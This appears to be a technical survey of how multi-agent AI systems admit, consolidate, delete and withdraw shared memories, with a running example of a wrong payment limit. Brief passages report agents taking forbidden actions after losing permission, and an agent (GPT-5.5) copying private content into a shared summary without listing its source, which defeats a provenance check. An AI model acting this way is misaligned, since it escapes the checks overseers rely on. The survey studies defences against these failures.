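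A harder test used public records of two outside coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. From a pool of 361 proposed memories, Qi and colleagues picked 133 high-impact cases for people to check. These were 11 that an automatic verification step had approved, 72 suspicious ones that GovMem's rule would have stored, and 50 borderline ones. The reviewers judged none safe to store automatically. They rejected 114 and said the other 19 needed further review.

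All 11 memories that had passed verification were among those rejected. Their supposed evidence was mostly routine output from testing software, lists of files, failed edits or the agent's account of its own debugging. The standard was strict, and even a true memory could fail if it was useless for later tasks. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so the result also doesn't show how often an ordinary proposal would be safe.

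People found these decisions difficult too. Two reviewers independently chose the same label for only 78 of the 133 cases, or 58.6%. Cohen's kappa was 0.208, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers mostly disagreed about whether to reject a case or send it for further review, and never agreed that a case was safe. A team that relies on human review therefore needs clear rules for what may be stored, as well as enough reviewers. Qi and colleagues also prepared a test of whether wrongly stored memories harm later decisions, but did not run it.

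### Judging finished runs

A gate has better evidence when a claim comes from a completed task. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model judges each finished run using results the agent could see, such as public software tests, error messages and confirmations on web pages. It scores from 1 to 5 whether the task was completed, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson applies elsewhere. MemGuard converts each score *v* to (*v* − 1)/4 and averages the results. If the model is unsure of a score, MemGuard uses the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

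In one MemGuard example, an agent had to edit a user's record in a table. It filtered the table, edited the first visible row and saw a confirmation, but never checked that it had the right row. The judging model gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average 0.44 after conversion. Agents can use a lesson as advice only if it has an average of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60. MemGuard therefore kept this one provisionally, as a warning to check that a row is the right one before editing it.

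MemGuard had the highest average score with all four models on all four benchmarks. The largest gain over ReasoningBank, the best earlier memory system in the comparison, was 7.9 percentage points on WebArena, a set of web tasks. On command-line and software tasks, the gains were 2.4–3.5 points. The tests used single agents learning from their own runs, so they did not measure what happens when a team of agents shares the lessons.

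The gate accounts for only part of this improvement. MemGuard also uses the scores later to rank, merge and retire lessons. Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used the scores only to decide what to admit. On WebArena, admission alone produced most of the gain over ReasoningBank for three of the four models. On the command-line tasks, most of the gain for every model came from the later uses.

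The judging model had a false-positive rate of 9.3% when the researchers compared about 52,000 of its decisions with the benchmarks' own results. They also followed 60 wrongly approved runs and found that later checks kept agents from using the lessons from 38 of them. MemGuard used 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than an agent with no memory and took 5 to 15 seconds longer. It still used fewer resources than ReasoningBank because agents needed fewer steps to finish.

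### Comparing a claim with the rest of the store

Some teams of agents debate before saving anything to shared memory, and the most confident agent can then decide what is saved. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent insists that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.* and the others give way. Confident critics can also block the correct answer, Steven Spielberg, when the agent proposing it is hesitant. If every agent is unsure, the team may save nothing useful.

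EquiMem ignores what the agents say about a claim and measures how the new entry would affect searches of the store. For stores that search by meaning, it computes

ρ = √(ρ_detect × ρ_align)

The value of ρ_detect is low if the new entry would be unusually close to many existing entries and so appear in many searches. EquiMem calculates ρ_align by comparing the results of each of the other agents' upcoming searches with and without the new entry. Large changes lower the score. EquiMem admits the entry if ρ is at least the median for recently admitted entries, and gives entries with lower scores less weight in later searches.

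Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with three debate systems, four kinds of memory and four benchmarks, and it did best in all 48 combinations. In one combination, accuracy on questions that require several facts was 32.3% without a safeguard, 42.1% with A-MemGuard and 56.4% with EquiMem. EquiMem makes no additional model calls and added less than 5% to the running time, compared with 50–94% for safeguards that use a model.

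These results measure how well the agents performed their tasks, not how many false entries reached the store. Most of the tests used one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The method also cannot directly check whether an entry is true. If a store contains several copies of the wrong request limit, a correct entry may score low because it changes many search results.

### Weighing false admissions against lost claims

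How strict a check should be depends on how much harm a false entry does compared with the benefit of a true one. Suppose that a false entry does harm *H*, a true entry brings benefit *B*, and a claim has probability *p* of being true. Admitting the claim is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). If a false entry does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the check should admit only claims that are more than 80% likely to be true.

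Losing a true memory can be as harmful as storing a false one. Further tests in *Memory Is a Derivation* used questions that a model could not answer without a correct memory. Replacing that memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84–93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 92.8–99.5 points. In a working team, though, an agent with no entry on the request limit could look the limit up, while an agent with a wrong entry might see no reason to.

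A gate's usefulness also depends on the proportion of proposed facts that are false. Half the facts in Zhang and Li's tests were false, but only a fifth of the naturally written memories in *Memory Is a Derivation* were unsupported. On one set of conversations, ConsistencyGate admitted 30% of false facts and 58% of correct ones. If a fifth of proposals were false, a gate with those rates would reduce the false share of the store from 20% to about 11% but discard 42% of the correct facts, a trade most teams would probably not accept.

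A refusal does less damage if someone can reverse it. Zahn and Chana's gate archives refused claims instead of deleting them, so the system can restore them later. This protects true claims only if agents or people go back to the archive. For a claim like the request limit, it would be simpler to hold the entry until an agent has read the provider's documentation.

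## Summarizing, merging and deleting entries

A write gate judges claims one at a time, so it does little to keep a whole store in order, even when each entry deserved its place. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that agents add to memory piecemeal as they work, and that duplicates, contradictions and stale entries build up over many sessions. Stores can also fill up. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store in the company's agent service holds at most 10,000 memories, and attempts to add more fail.

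Useful entries also become hard to find. *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that recorded a user's nut allergy in one conversation and their love of baking in another. A search for advice on baking recipes ranked the allergy eleventh, but the assistant read only the top five results.

Consolidation is supposed to fix these problems. It also gives a model a chance to catch wrong entries, because the model processes related entries side by side. But each change the model makes can also remove true information or add false information.

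### One consolidation pass

Suppose the store now holds four entries on the payment limit. The original note, the setup guide and a weekly summary all give it as 100, while a newer entry from the provider's documentation gives 60. The design of *MindMemOS* shows what a pass over entries like these involves.

The pass starts with recently added entries that no earlier pass has processed. For each one, the system fetches the active entries about the same person, organization or thing. This takes much less computation than comparing every entry with every other, but it can miss relevant evidence filed under a different subject. If an agent filed the refused requests under the invoicing job, the model will decide what the payment limit is without seeing them.

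A model then groups the entries by problem, such as conflicts, duplicates, fragments that belong together and entries of little value. Grouping mistakes carry over into the later steps. For example, if the provider also runs a test service with a limit of 100, the model could mistake correct entries about the two services for a contradiction and archive one of them.

In a second call, the model plans the changes. Merging the three entries that give 100 would free space in the search results, which would help because write-backs often crowded out the correction in the Memory Echo experiments. But if the merged entry lists all three as sources, a reader may take them for independent support, and if it lists none, nobody can trace the figure back to the test.

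Merging can also add claims. In the allergy example, the original records list a severe nut allergy and the avoidance of tree nuts. The merged record adds an instruction to the assistant to avoid peanut butter, a sensible precaution that appears in neither original. A later reader will assume that it came from the user. Lu and colleagues checked 59 merges for unsupported numbers and dates and found none, but that check would not catch an added food.

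MindMemOS settles a conflict by archiving the older entry. This gives the right result for the payment limit only because the entry with 60 happens to be newer. In the designers' own example, a store contains the true statement that Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin* and later receives the false one that he is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*. MindMemOS then archives the true statement. The benchmark counts this as a success because it defines the latest statement as correct.

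On that benchmark, consolidation raised accuracy from 37.7% to 45.9% with GPT-4o-mini and from 54.5% to 58.5% with GPT-5-mini, while archiving about a fifth of the active entries. The researchers had removed the dates from the text given to the answering model, so without consolidation it had little basis for choosing between conflicting entries. The gain shows that a consolidation pass can apply a rule about dates in advance, but not that it can identify which of two claims is true.

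MindMemOS keeps archived entries and links them to their replacements, but ordinary searches no longer return the archived entries. When the order of events or the identity of the subject is uncertain, the planning model is supposed to add a link instead of archiving anything.

### How repeated rewriting changes a claim

While a single rewrite can drop a "probably", repeated rewriting can change the claim itself. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call this semantic drift in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. In their example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". A summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one strengthens it to "loves very spicy food", and the assistant eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. Each version looks like a fair summary of the previous one, so a check that compares only neighbouring versions might pass them all.

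They measure drift after *T* rewrites as

δ = 1 − sim(E(*M*_T), E(*K*))

Here *M*_T is the current memory, *K* is the true content, E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how similar two such lists are. If each rewrite adds at most ε to the drift, the drift after *T* rewrites is at most *T*ε. With ε = 0.005, a hundred rewrites could produce a drift of 0.5. If the system corrects the memory against a permanent log of the original observations every ten rewrites, the drift stays below about 0.05, plus whatever errors the correction does not remove.

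This is an upper limit and doesn't predict how fast real memories drift. The argument also assumes that the correction works, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments. The measure works poorly for facts like the request limit. It would probably show little drift between "100 requests per minute" and "60 requests per minute" because they have nearly the same wording and subject.

### Lessons that got worse with each update

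*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated updating under conditions that should have favoured it. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, in which a solver works out a rule from a few example grids. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to the puzzles and had it write lessons from them.

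In one version, the model updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set repeatedly. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. In the static control, the model saw all the solutions together and wrote its lessons in a single update. Its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory this way. The solutions were therefore good enough, and repetition alone did no harm. The damage came from updating the lessons piece by piece. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the experiments show it solving about that share.)

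A repeat of the experiment, with ten runs, used 33 puzzles that the model sometimes but not always solved without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. After ten passes, the model failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved inflates the no-memory accuracy, but it can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

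Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories as they saw fit. The table shows the agents' percentage accuracy on the same kind of puzzle.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The drop from the peak overstates the decline, because the best of many measurements is partly luck. Compared with having no memory, two models ended 10 points worse, one ended the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points better. Long prompts did not cause the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

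### What went wrong in the updates

When the model had to consolidate at every step, it routinely combined puzzles of different types into one lesson. It could tell the types apart, because it eventually stored examples of all six when it was allowed to keep raw examples. This took 71 steps and 568 examples. Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In simulated household tasks, lessons about putting an object somewhere interfered with lessons about cleaning it first. When all the puzzles came from one family, the lessons fitted those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations.

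On WebShop, a simulated shop, a single stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the product. The success rate rose when the researchers deleted that procedure.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the update caused the harm by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricting what it could see or change.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
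|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the existing ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the existing lessons as well raised it by another 20. Although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, the greater harm apparently came from the model reading its earlier lessons while it wrote new ones. Write-backs reproduce errors in the same way. Agents that could delete lessons did 14 points better than agents that could only add them.

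In AppWorld, however, two of the four models did best with written lessons rather than raw records. Raw records also grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of summary. They recommend keeping the records and consolidating them only when there is a reason to, not after every task.

### Twenty cycles of MemDream

Lu and colleagues report a milder decline for MemDream, which maintains an assistant's memory of its conversations. One model writes test questions about parts of the memory that look weak because they have few links, closely resemble other records or have gone unread for a long time. When a search fails to find the answer, a second model works out why. A third repairs the memory by extracting facts from long passages, merging records, writing summaries or demoting records of little value. The system then repeats the search to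 see whether the repair helped.

MemDream normally runs two or three cycles. In a stress test published in September 2026, the researchers ran 20 cycles on each of nine long conversations. The number of records grew from 308 to 331. The rate of invented content in MemDream's summaries fell from 26.6% to 24.7%, and the share of names and similar details that came from the original conversation rose from 78.1% to 82.4%. But retention of rare facts fell by roughly 12–13%, and the quality of the assistant's answers fell by about the same amount.

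Invented content did not accumulate, but its rate was high from the beginning. Repeated summarizing lost some rare facts, as one would expect, because a detail that appears once is easy to leave out. After three cycles, 96% of the rare facts remained.

MemDream's tests cannot detect a false entry. The system copies the expected answer to each test question directly from the memory, so a repair succeeds if it makes the stored text easier to find. If the memory held the wrong request limit, MemDream would probably make that error easier to find.

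### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ less than they first appear to, because answers got worse in both, even though the rate of invented content stayed level in MemDream. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the agent could solve puzzles, so their results do not show how much of the decline came from invented content and how much from lost detail.

The material also differed. To preserve a fact from a conversation, the model only has to copy it correctly, but a lesson has to state a rule that works for new cases. A small change in wording that leaves a fact intact may make a rule too broad.

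The timing of new information may matter more. MemDream ran its 20 cycles on finished conversations, with all the material already in the store. The puzzle solver had to revise its lessons after each puzzle without seeing the whole set. The puzzle solver's static control, which is closer to MemDream's situation, did not decline.

MemDream also changes less at a time. It repairs places where a search failed, links its summaries to their sources and demotes records without erasing them. The puzzle experiment suggests that such limits help, since every restriction on rewriting raised accuracy. But MemDream also uses models trained for their particular jobs, which could account for part of the difference. Nobody has run both methods on the same material, so none of these explanations has been tested directly. Both studies also used single agents' memories with no planted errors. In the MemDoctor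 experiment, which did plant errors, most survived repeated merging.

### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic offers a consolidation feature called dreaming, which it announced at a developer conference in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Dreaming is still a research preview and is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers.

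In a dream, Claude reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it found in the transcripts. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. Developers can give general instructions, such as to focus on coding style, but Anthropic warns that an instruction to change a particular sentence will generally have no effect. Developers have to make such corrections by editing the new store directly.

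Dreaming never changes the original store. A developer can watch what Claude reads and writes during the process, inspect the new store, and then use or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. Lu and colleagues describe dreaming's merges and deletions as permanent, which contradicts this documentation. The changes become permanent only if the developer later deletes the original store, which Anthropic suggests as an option once agents have switched to the new one.

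Access to transcripts helps Claude correct errors. If the sessions include the transcript of the payment test, Claude could notice that the test ran across two clock minutes; otherwise it sees only the entries. Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value has the weakness already described, and so does looking for patterns across agents. The launch post lists "workflows that agents converge on" among the things dreaming can find, but agents also converge when they have all read the same wrong entry.

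The main performance figure comes from a customer, the legal AI company Harvey, whose completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests with dreaming, according to Anthropic. The post does not give the number of tasks, the starting rate or what else changed, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from dreaming. The completion rate also doesn't measure whether the new memories were accurate.

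### Deciding what to delete

Systems decide which entries to delete based on their age, their use, their similarity to other entries, or how well agents perform when using them. Each of these rules can keep a false entry and delete a true one.

| Rule | False entry it can keep | True entry it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old entries | A recent mistake | An old fact that still holds |
| Delete entries that agents rarely retrieve | A popular mistake | A fact that agents need once a year |
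| Delete entries that resemble others | One copy of a repeated mistake | A second, independent finding |
| Delete entries linked to poor results | A mistake with no visible cost, such as a limit that is too low | A correct entry that agents use on hard tasks |

Many systems combine these rules. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give every entry a strength between 0 and 1 that fades with time:

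*v* = *v*₀ exp(−λ*d*ᵝ), where λ = λ₀ exp(−μ*I*)

Here *v*₀ is the starting strength, *d* is the entry's age in days and *I* is its importance. Importance is a weighted sum of the entry's relevance to recent conversations, how often agents retrieve it and how new it is. More important entries fade more slowly. Entries with an importance of at least 0.7 go into a long-term layer with β = 0.8, and those below 0.3 go into a short-term layer with β = 1.2. With λ₀ = 0.1, an entry of zero importance in the short-term layer loses half its strength in about five days. Each retrieval restores some strength. The system deletes an entry once its strength falls below a threshold or it has gone unused for a set time.

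The formula does not depend on whether an entry is true, so a false entry can outlast a true one. Suppose the billing agent retrieves the false limit of 100 every night, which gives that entry an importance of 0.8. Another entry correctly records that the payment service closes for two hours every 31 December, but nobody needs it for most of the year, so its importance is 0.1. If μ is 2 and both entries start at full strength, after 30 days the false limit has a strength of 0.74 and the true closing time has 0.008. These figures leave out the strength that the false entry regains each night, which would widen the gap.

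When two entries contradict each other, FadeMem weakens the older one:

*v* → *v* exp(−ρ min(*g*/*W*, 1))

The gap *g* is the number of days between the two entries, *W* is the gap at which the effect reaches its maximum, and ρ sets the size of the effect. With ρ = 1 and *W* = 30, a new entry reduces the strength of one that has stood for 30 days or more by 63%, even if the new entry is wrong. The rule helps less when an error is corrected sooner, and a correction that arrives after one day reduces the error's strength by only 3%.

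Merging can also make an error last longer. When FadeMem merges *k* related entries, it divides their fading rate by 1 + ln *k*, on the grounds that several memories support the result. Merging four entries roughly doubles the time that an entry of zero importance in the short-term layer takes to lose half its strength, from 5 days to 10. If all four came from the same badly timed test, the error lasts longer even though merging added no evidence for it.

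In a simulated 30-day test, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using all of it. FadeMem still lost almost a fifth of the critical facts. It also chose the right way to handle a contradiction in only 66.2% of cases, compared with 87.1% for ordinary updates. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for these decisions. A current model would probably do better, but it would not change the formulas.

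### Overwriting and keeping the original records

A deletion rule does less damage if the system can reverse its effects. MemDream demotes a record by multiplying its weight in searches by 0.2, and raises the weight again if the record later proves useful. When Lu and colleagues made the system delete such records outright, its average score for answers fell from 55.1 to 41.0, which was lower than the 52.1 it scored without any of this maintenance.

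Demoting or archiving an entry keeps its old text, but the system still has to decide which entries a search returns. If every entry stays searchable, the crowding and contradictions that consolidation was supposed to remove come back. Permanent logs of what agents did are therefore more useful for later checks than for everyday reading, though they take up space and may contain private information.

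Some systems keep originals only for a while. In Anthropic's memory stores, every change to a memory saves a copy of the new version, and nobody can alter that copy's text unnoticed. The service may delete copies after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a memory that still exists. Developers who want a longer history have to export it. A version history also cannot restore a qualifier, such as "probably", that was never saved to the store.

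## Withdrawing an error and everything derived from it

Correcting the original request-limit entry from 100 to 60 does not change the setup guide, the invoicing job or the note that attributes the problem to the network. Like a retraction notice in science, the correction does not automatically reach the copies. The copies can also crowd the correction out of search results, as in the Memory Echo experiments.

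Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the harm from leaving such copies in place. They simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions drawn from the facts. They corrected each wrong fact twenty steps after it arrived. On 462 later questions, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. When they instead replaced the outdated conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length, the assistant was right 99.1% of the time, so the extra text itself did little harm.

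### Storing beliefs with their reasons

Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system for this problem in 1979, and Johan de Kleer described an assumption-based version in 1986. Both systems store each belief with the reasons for it, called justifications. According to *PACMI* (2026), which adapts the idea to agent memory, Doyle's system relabels a belief when its justification loses its support.

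A justification lists the beliefs that together support a conclusion. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, meaning that every belief on the list is in. Otherwise it is "out". (Doyle's justifications can also require that some other belief be out. The request limit could rest partly on the absence of any known refusals, and would then fall as soon as an agent recorded one.)

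Here is part of the payment example in this form. An agent has noticed that the test ran across two clock minutes, so it withdraws the assumption in the second row.

| Belief | Justifications | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepted 100 requests in 60 seconds | The test log | In |
| The whole test fell within one counting period | Assumed | Out |
| The limit is 100 a minute | Both beliefs above, together | Out |
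| Plan: run the invoicing job at 90 a minute | The limit is 100 | Out |
| A rate of 50 a minute is safe | Either the limit is 100, or another job ran at 50 for a month without refusals | In |

The system first labels the assumption "out", along with everything derived from it: the limit, the plan and the belief that 50 is safe. It then restores any of these beliefs that still have a valid justification. The belief that 50 is safe returns because the month of logs supports it and does not depend on the test. The plan has no other support, so it stays out. The system repeats this second step until nothing changes.

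Labelling everything out first prevents beliefs from justifying each other. If an agent had "confirmed" the limit against the setup guide derived from it, a system that checked only whether each belief still had a justification would keep both. When both are labelled out first, neither can return without independent support.

De Kleer's system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. The belief about 50 would have two sets, only one of which includes the assumption about the counting period. Withdrawing that assumption rules out that set and leaves the other. The system can also work with several sets of assumptions at once, so an agent could compare what follows from a limit of 100 with what follows from a limit of 60.

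A belief that is out is unsupported, which is different from being false. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) draws the same distinction between removing a belief and asserting its opposite. Once the assumption is withdrawn, the store has no limit on record. Only the figure of 60 from the documentation shows that the plan to send 90 requests a minute is wrong. *PACMI* adds that withdrawal should not erase anything, since the old record is still the right answer to a question about the past, such as why the job was sending 90 requests a minute in March.

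Truth maintenance does not identify which assumption is faulty, and it needs justifications that notes written in ordinary language rarely contain. In *PACMI*'s benchmark, annotations supply the links between entries, and extracting those links from text remains future work.

### Which links a repair needs

Most current designs record an entry's parents but not, as a justification would, which of them the entry needs. The limit of 100 needs both of its parents, while the belief about 50 needs only one of its two. Chae and colleagues describe an existing repair method that keeps any entry with one unaffected parent. It would wrongly keep the limit of 100, because the test log is still accurate. A method that withdraws every descendant would wrongly discard the belief about 50. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, only about a quarter of a corrected fact's descendants were wrong.

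They then tested whether a system could work with fewer links by having a model list only the entries that had materially supported each conclusion. When conclusions were five steps deep, these links led to only about half of a corrected fact's descendants, but to 95–100% of the descendants that were wrong. Randomly chosen links, equal in number and accuracy, led to about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

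The model's links worked because they nearly always included what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of parents that is enough to force the conclusion. While those parents hold, changes to the others cannot affect the conclusion. Recording only the parents whose individual failure would overturn a conclusion is not enough. The belief about 50 survives the loss of either of its two supports, so a system following that rule would record neither and would keep the belief even after both had failed.

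With the shorter lists of links, the system had to rederive 44–57% fewer conclusions. But each conclusion in the simulation followed from its parents by a fixed logical rule, unlike an agent's diagnosis of failed payments, and the repair step could consult every parent, including those missing from the list.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to stored results of safety checks. An agent remembers that a software library passed verification. Weeks later, a security notice revokes a signing key that the library depends on through another component. The notice names only the key, so a search for the library does not find the notice. The paper's system, Tether, saves the exact versions that each result depended on. Before an agent reads a result, Tether searches the whole store for upstream failures and, if it finds one, changes "passed" to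 "unsettled". The agent then repeats the check.

In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that had a failed dependency. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of such items and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was just as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks. When the ordinary memory's writer and reader could see the entire store, agents still published 25% of such items.

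### Linking entries to actions

A team also needs to know which actions depend on a withdrawn entry. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) connects sources, entries and actions in one graph. A link can record, for example, that one entry summarizes another or that an agent used an entry to justify an action. When a source is withdrawn, the system marks the entries derived from it and keeps them for later inspection. It checks their origins again when an agent proposes to act on them.

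MAP-Graph gives each entry a trust score:

ρ = *S* × *I* × *F* × *P* × *V* × *A*, limited to the range 0–1

*S* is the lowest trust among the original sources, *I* is a penalty for suspect ancestors, and *F* is a discount for rewriting. *P* is 1 if the agent may read the entry and 0 if not. *V* is a small bonus for highly trusted ancestors, and *A* is the writer's reliability. A summary with *S* = 0.8, *F* = 0.87, *A* = 0.95 and the other factors at 1 scores 0.66, which is enough for an ordinary action (threshold 0.60) but not for a high-risk one (0.85). If the source behind it is withdrawn, *I* drops to 0.15 and the score drops to 0.10, which is too low even for answering a question (0.30).

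The researchers tested the system on 2,700 simulated tasks with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In 450 of the tasks, an agent lost permission to use a source partway through. Agents with an ordinary shared store took the forbidden action in 48% of these tasks. A system that had the same labels but did not trace ancestry allowed the action in 39%, and MAP-Graph never allowed it. Without the check at the time of action, MAP-Graph allowed it in 35%, so recording the links was not enough by itself.

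Across tasks, MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response 72.7% of the time. Most of its 737 errors were safe responses that differed from the correct one, such as hiding part of an entry instead of blocking the action. It allowed a forbidden action in 41 tasks.

The withdrawals in this test were explicit announcements about permission. MAP-Graph does not discover that an entry is false, and its designers say that it does not perform automatic truth maintenance. It also has no equivalent of Doyle's second step, so an entry with one withdrawn source and one sound source stays marked. The system would therefore block a high-risk action based on the belief that 50 requests a minute is safe.

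### Replacing entries in a live service

In May 2026, Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a memory service their own group runs. They wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts to see whether the newer entry would replace the older one. When both entries got into the store, the newer one replaced the older every time (90 of 90), within about six seconds.

Overall, though, the service recorded a replacement in only 98 of the 200 cases, including eight in which the two entries came from different pairs about the same fact. A duplicate check had rejected 206 of the 400 entries before they reached the contradiction detector. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of these rejections, but a service like this can reject a correction because its wording resembles the error's. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates.

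In the researchers' lineage test, the service correctly rebuilt all 50 chains of four linked entries, though the test program had supplied the links. Agents in the same group found new facts in 117 of 120 searches, while agents outside it found none in 80 searches. In a separate test, a new fact took a median of 0.83 seconds to become visible. A corrected entry could therefore reach a team quickly, but the researchers did not test whether replacing an entry affected the entries derived from it.

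### Commit and rollback

A team may keep working during a repair. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) warns that an agent reading memory then could get a revised fact alongside an old summary or plan. The repair method in *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) therefore withdraws all affected entries first and makes each one available again only after validating its replacement.

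*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a more general solution from databases, the transaction, which groups changes so that they take effect together or not at all. An agent first writes an entry as a draft, which other agents normally cannot see. Before committing the draft, the software checks its evidence, dates, parent entries and any conflict with existing entries. It blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while new drafts are waiting to be committed.

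If a committed entry later proves wrong, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and sets summaries aside until someone can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone and lists the rest as damage already done. In the payment example, a team can reset the invoicing job, but last week's failed payments will still be late. *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system for agents, also treats effects that have left the system as something to audit or compensate for.

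Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 cases. MemTX had the highest success rate with four of five models (81–96%). With the fifth, GPT-5.5, it succeeded in 75.6% of cases, compared with 77.8% for a version of Cordon to which the researchers had added cascading withdrawal. In 24 refund scenarios, MemTX led to no harmful refunds with any model, while the extended Cordon led to them in 17–25% of scenarios. Removing cascading withdrawal from MemTX lowered its success rate by about 11 percentage points. The researchers designed the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, which favours MemTX.

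An automated search through 5.5 million small combinations of entries and transactions found no case where the repair missed a recorded descendant. However, in two of the longest chains, MemTX withdrew all the bad entries but did not rebuild the correct conclusion.

Agents could also get around the protection by resubmitting an entry. MemTX rejects an outdated entry that arrives after a correction, but if the agent resubmits it in a new transaction, the software no longer treats it as late and decides by the rank of its source. With three of the five models, no system stopped any of the outdated entries in these cases.

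### When agents do not say where an entry came from

Withdrawal reaches derived entries only through recorded links. In one group of MemTX's harder cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. The software would have blocked the summary if the agent had listed the private entry as its parent. GPT-5.5 copied the content without listing the entry, so the software had no link to check. Every model failed every case in this group with all nine systems. A repair would miss the documentation agent's unlinked line in the setup guide for the same reason.

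Tether has the same weakness. When users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check it affected, the share of failing items that agents published rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Under MAP-Graph's formula, a missing source link can raise an entry's score. An entry with no recorded source gets *S* = 0.8, so an unlinked copy of a withdrawn claim could score 0.76, while the linked summary in the example above scores 0.10.

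Software can record links between entries without relying on the agent. MAP-Graph links each new entry to all the entries the agent writing it had retrieved and all the sources that agent could see. But *MemShift* (2026) points out that a list of what an agent read only approximates what its conclusion depends on. If an agent retrieves five entries and uses one, its conclusion will appear to depend on all five, so withdrawing one of the other four may remove the conclusion unnecessarily.

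A model can also look for missing links. In *TRACE* (2026), one step proposes earlier statements that a new observation might undermine, and another checks each pair against the original records. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later chat about trains does not. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so the method may miss some dependencies.

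Consolidation makes it harder to find what was derived from an error because, as Ding and colleagues note, lossy summarizing destroys the lineage that a withdrawal would follow. Agents can also derive a deleted lesson again from the logs of runs that used it, so the logs need attention too. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, version and reason behind each claim, along with any unresolved checks from earlier revisions.

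### Choosing what to check

If the store has not withdrawn an outdated entry, the agent reading it has to catch the problem, often with time for only a few checks. As described earlier, agents in Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (August 2026) that could check two of six inherited memories usually left a ban on a discount unchecked.

The experiment follows a fictional calendar. A record from day 31 supports the ban, and in half of the episodes a record from day 68 withdraws it. On day 76, the agent chooses which two memories to check. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent picks one of five actions. To find out how much the choice of checks mattered, Nakayashiki let some agents see the two records they had asked for. For others, he used one of the two checks to show the record behind the ban.

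When the ban was out of date, agents that chose their own checks followed the current record in 34 of 150 episodes. With one check reassigned, they did so in 145 of 150. When the ban was still in force, reassigning a check changed decisions by no more than two percentage points. In a repeat with ten other models, agents with an outdated ban followed the current record in 92 of 250 episodes when they chose their own checks and in 247 of 250 with one check reassigned.

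Agents were much more likely to check the ban when they had more checks to spend.

| Checks allowed | Agents that checked the ban | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
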